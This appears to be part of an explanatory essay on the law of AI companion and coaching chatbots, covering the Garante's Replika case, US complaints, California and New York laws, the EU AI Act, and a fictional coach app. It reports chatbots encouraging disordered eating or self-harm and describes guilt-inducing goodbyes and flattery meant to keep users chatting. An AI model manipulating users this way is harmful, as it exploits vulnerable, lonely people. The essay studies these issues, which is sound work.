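The Garante also objected to the coaching claims. Luka advertised that Replika could teach coping skills, calm anxiety and help users work towards goals such as socializing. According to the order, these features could increase the risks to vulnerable people because they act on a person's mood. The Garante cited no study of the features' effects, and the infringements it later found did not include the coaching claims.

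Those infringements concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It requires a company to have a recognised legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for each use of personal data. The Garante ruled that a contract couldn't be the basis for using children's data, because Italian law doesn't let children make contracts of this kind.

Luka blocked access from Italy and added an age check, with a 24-hour delay before a rejected user could enter another birth date. In June 2023 the Garante suspended the block, subject to six conditions, including these checks, an updated privacy policy and plans for reporting inappropriate replies.

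The authority also asked how Replika used people's conversations. Luka answered that it improved its model with users' reactions to replies, their answers about how a session made them feel, and short pieces of the surrounding conversation, after removing names and other identifiers. A user who answered the mood question during a coaching session therefore also helped develop the product.

In February 2024 the Garante sent Luka formal charges. Luka neither replied nor asked for a hearing. In its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Garante judged the app as it was on 2 February 2023. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of data, including training the model. The privacy policy was available only in English, did not explain how long Luka kept data and could mislead users about transfers to the United States. Luka also had no working age check. The Garante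 dropped a charge about children's consent because Luka had not meant to offer the service to minors.

In 2025, a child who had lied about their age to register could still enter their real birth date later and keep the account. A rejected user could also avoid the 24-hour delay by using a private browser window and a different email address. The Garante gave Luka 30 days to correct these faults and the remaining problems in its privacy policy.

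In *AI*, a press release of 19 May 2025, the Garante announced a €5 million fine against Luka and a separate investigation into how the company trained its model. Luka appealed, and in May 2026 the authority's website still described the appeal as pending.

People tell a coach about panic attacks or medication, and the GDPR gives health data extra protection. Luka argued that users who volunteer such details have explicitly consented to its use of them. The Garante never ruled on this argument, though it matters a great deal for coaching. The 2023 order had listed the relevant article among the suspected violations, but the Garante left it out of the 2024 charges.

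Luka also claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have made the Dutch authority responsible for the case. The Garante rejected this claim because Luka had supplied no company name, address or documents. In March 2026 a Rome court accepted a similar argument from OpenAI and annulled the Garante's €15 million fine on the company. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary on the judgment, the court held that the Garante had lost its authority over the case once OpenAI's Irish establishment was recognised. Luka would still have to prove that its Dutch establishment existed, but if it did so, it might win its appeal without the court deciding whether Replika had protected children.

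So far the emergency block has probably changed Replika more than the fine has. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) makes a similar point about ChatGPT, which gained a privacy notice and age checks within weeks of a temporary Italian ban.

### The American complaint and the wider inquiry

In January 2025 three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, to investigate Luka. The Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People’s Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* (2025) summarises their complaint, which alleged that Luka's marketing and product design were deceptive and that its advertising targeted vulnerable people. Adam Billen of Encode, one of the groups, called Replika a manipulative platform "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

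These are allegations, and the FTC doesn't have to act on such a petition. It doesn't appear to have announced any finding against Luka since. Replika's promise of care contrasts with its own help page, which might help the complainants. Luka might benefit from the fact that most trial participants gave up the app easily.

The FTC has paid more attention to larger companies. Shortly before the complaint, it referred a case about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department. EPIC's *Federal Trade Commission Refers Complaint to the Justice Department* (2025) quotes the FTC's statement that it had "reason to believe" Snap was breaking the law or about to. The FTC gave no details, and the referral does not establish that Snap broke the law.

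In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. It sent orders to Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI, but not to Luka, Replika's developer. The FTC uses this kind of inquiry to gather information, not to accuse companies of breaking the law. The Tech Justice Law Project (2025) welcomed the FTC's questions about how the companies test for psychological and developmental risks.

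### California's and New York's companion laws

American states have written rules specifically for companion chatbots. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* lists New York's S-3008C and California's SB 243 among the first enacted. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. The table compares the two laws as enacted, with California's provisions taken from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025).

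| Subject | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a companion | A chatbot with human-like replies that is capable of meeting social needs and sustaining a relationship | A system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted emotional questions and keeping up a personal dialogue |
| Saying that it is AI | Required if a reasonable person would be misled | Required when a conversation begins (at most once a day) and every three hours if it continues |
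| Suicidal users | A published protocol, including referral to crisis services | A protocol for detecting and responding to suicidal statements, including referral to crisis services |
| Minors | Disclosure, a break reminder every three hours and limits on sexual content | No separate rules |
| Who can sue | Anyone injured by a violation | The state attorney general |

California's definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid it by calling its product a coach or an assistant. Customer service bots, some video game characters and some smart speakers are exempt. Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill could cover "study buddy" chatbots that encourage students and keep up a dialogue with them. The definition would probably cover Sunnie, the student coach in Flourish, but not Noora, which doesn't allow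 free chat.

New York's definition is narrower in one respect, because it covers only chatbots that combine memory, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue. A coach that remembered its users but never asked how they felt might fall outside it. New York requires reminders that the chatbot is AI even when nobody is confused, although experiments suggest that telling people this does little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

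California's rules for minors apply only if the operator knows that a user is a minor. A company that never asks about age therefore has fewer duties than one that checks, which is close to the opposite of the Garante's approach.

From July 2027, operators in California must also report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean more suicidal users, more users overall or better detection. An earlier draft of the law, preserved by LegiPlex, would have required regular outside audits, but the legislature removed that requirement.

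People who sue successfully in California can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. In New York, the attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day.

In their analysis of SB 243, *Senate Third Reading* (2025), California legislative staff gave "emotional manipulation risks" as the problem the bill addressed. Yet most of the enacted rules concern disclosure, suicide and sexual content, and none restricts chatbots' use of guilt, flattery or pressure to keep users from leaving. It is also unclear whether the suicide and self-harm protocol would cover encouragement of disordered eating, which Replika gave one simulated user.

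### What California did next

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. According to ArcaMax, AB 1064 would have barred companion chatbots for minors if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Makers of general-purpose language models would have had trouble meeting that standard because they can't test every possible conversation.

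A narrower law, SB 1119, followed on 10 September 2026. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT. The law sets time limits for minors and requires safety plans and built-in mental health resources. If a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, its operator must alert the parents, and companies that fail to act could face legal liability.

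The alerts could bring help to a teenager in danger, but they could also discourage teenagers from mentioning suicidal thoughts, particularly those who confide in a chatbot because they are afraid to tell their parents. Researchers will need to check how many alerts parents receive and whether teenagers disclose suicidal thoughts less often after the law takes effect.

Another bill, SB 300, would amend SB 243. In July 2026, it was awaiting a decision by the Assembly Appropriations Committee, according to LegiScan's *CA SB300* (2026).

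### The EU's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating emotional pressure on adults. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

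A second ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It also applies only where there is significant harm. Loneliness is not on the list, though a regulator might argue that severe isolation is a social situation. No authority appears to have applied either ban to a companion app yet.

### A coach that makes its user feel guilty

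Suppose Mina, who is 19, downloads Anchor, a fictional app advertised as a "confidence coach" that "reduces anxiety". It remembers what she tells it and asks each evening how she feels. When she says goodbye, it replies, "So you're leaving me on my own again?"

| Feature | US consumer law | California's SB 243 and New York's law | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls itself a coach | Covered if the description misleads people | No rule about the title | Covered if the description misleads people |
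| Claims to reduce anxiety | Deceptive without sound evidence | No rule | Consumer law forbids misleading claims |
| Sends a guilt-inducing goodbye | Possibly unfair, if the injury is substantial | No rule | Banned only if the AI Act's conditions are met |

Anchor faces few legal problems for calling itself a coach, because licensing laws restrict who can practise as a psychologist but usually don't require coaches to have a licence. If it called itself a therapist, it could face accusations like those in the Consumer Federation of America's *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), a complaint about chatbot characters that pose as mental health professionals. Both state laws would probably treat Anchor as a companion whatever it called itself, so it would need a suicide protocol.

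Anchor's anxiety claim is its easiest feature to challenge. American law forbids claims likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, and the FTC expects companies to have scientific support for health claims. Anchor's maker would need evidence about anxiety in particular. Student satisfaction would not be enough, nor would a trial like Flourish's, which detected no effect on anxiety.

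The law is much harder to apply to Anchor's goodbye message. To call it unfair, the FTC would have to show substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. In the experiment on farewell messages, similar replies kept people in the chat for less than half a minute longer than a neutral goodbye. A single message is therefore very unlikely to meet that standard or the AI Act's requirement of significant harm. A case would be stronger if it showed a long pattern, such as an app keeping an isolated user from sleeping or pressing her to buy an upgrade each time she tried to leave.

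Anchor might also praise every plan Mina proposes or change its personality overnight, and either could matter more to her than the goodbye. Neither state law forbids these behaviors or requires notice of a personality change. In the EU, the GDPR would at least let her request a copy of her personal data, which could include the list of her father's likely objections.

### How strict should the rules be?

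Supporters of stricter rules argue that companies control the design and profit from longer use, while users see only the conversation. They also distrust the industry's influence on the laws. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) reports that the advocacy group Common Sense Media blamed technology lobbying for the failure of AB 1064.

Industry opponents of AB 1064 told lawmakers that it would threaten innovation and put Californian companies at a disadvantage. Some companies have accepted milder rules. Tom Pickett, chief executive of the mental health company Headspace, told Axios that SB 243 struck a "reasonable balance", and OpenAI supported SB 1119. Their support doesn't fully answer the objection, because large companies can afford lawyers and safety staff that small developers can't.

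Strict liability for conversations about distress could also reduce access to help. A cautious company might make its chatbot answer every mention of despair with a hotline number, even when the user wanted to practise telling a friend about it. That would be a loss for people who can't easily pay for therapy.

The argument that adults should be free to choose is strongest against rules that limit what kinds of companion are allowed. Adults may want a romantic partner or a flattering friend, and many Replika users suffered when Luka removed a feature they had chosen. The argument is much weaker against a rule requiring evidence for health claims, because people choose better when they know what a product can do.

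A rule against pressuring people who have said goodbye would also restrict adults very little, because they could still talk as long as they liked. Flourish's farewells would already comply. The rule would be hard to word, though. A ban on making users feel guilty would stop Anchor's message but not the more effective "one more thing", and a broader ban might stop a coach from reminding Mina, as she leaves, to ring her aunt.
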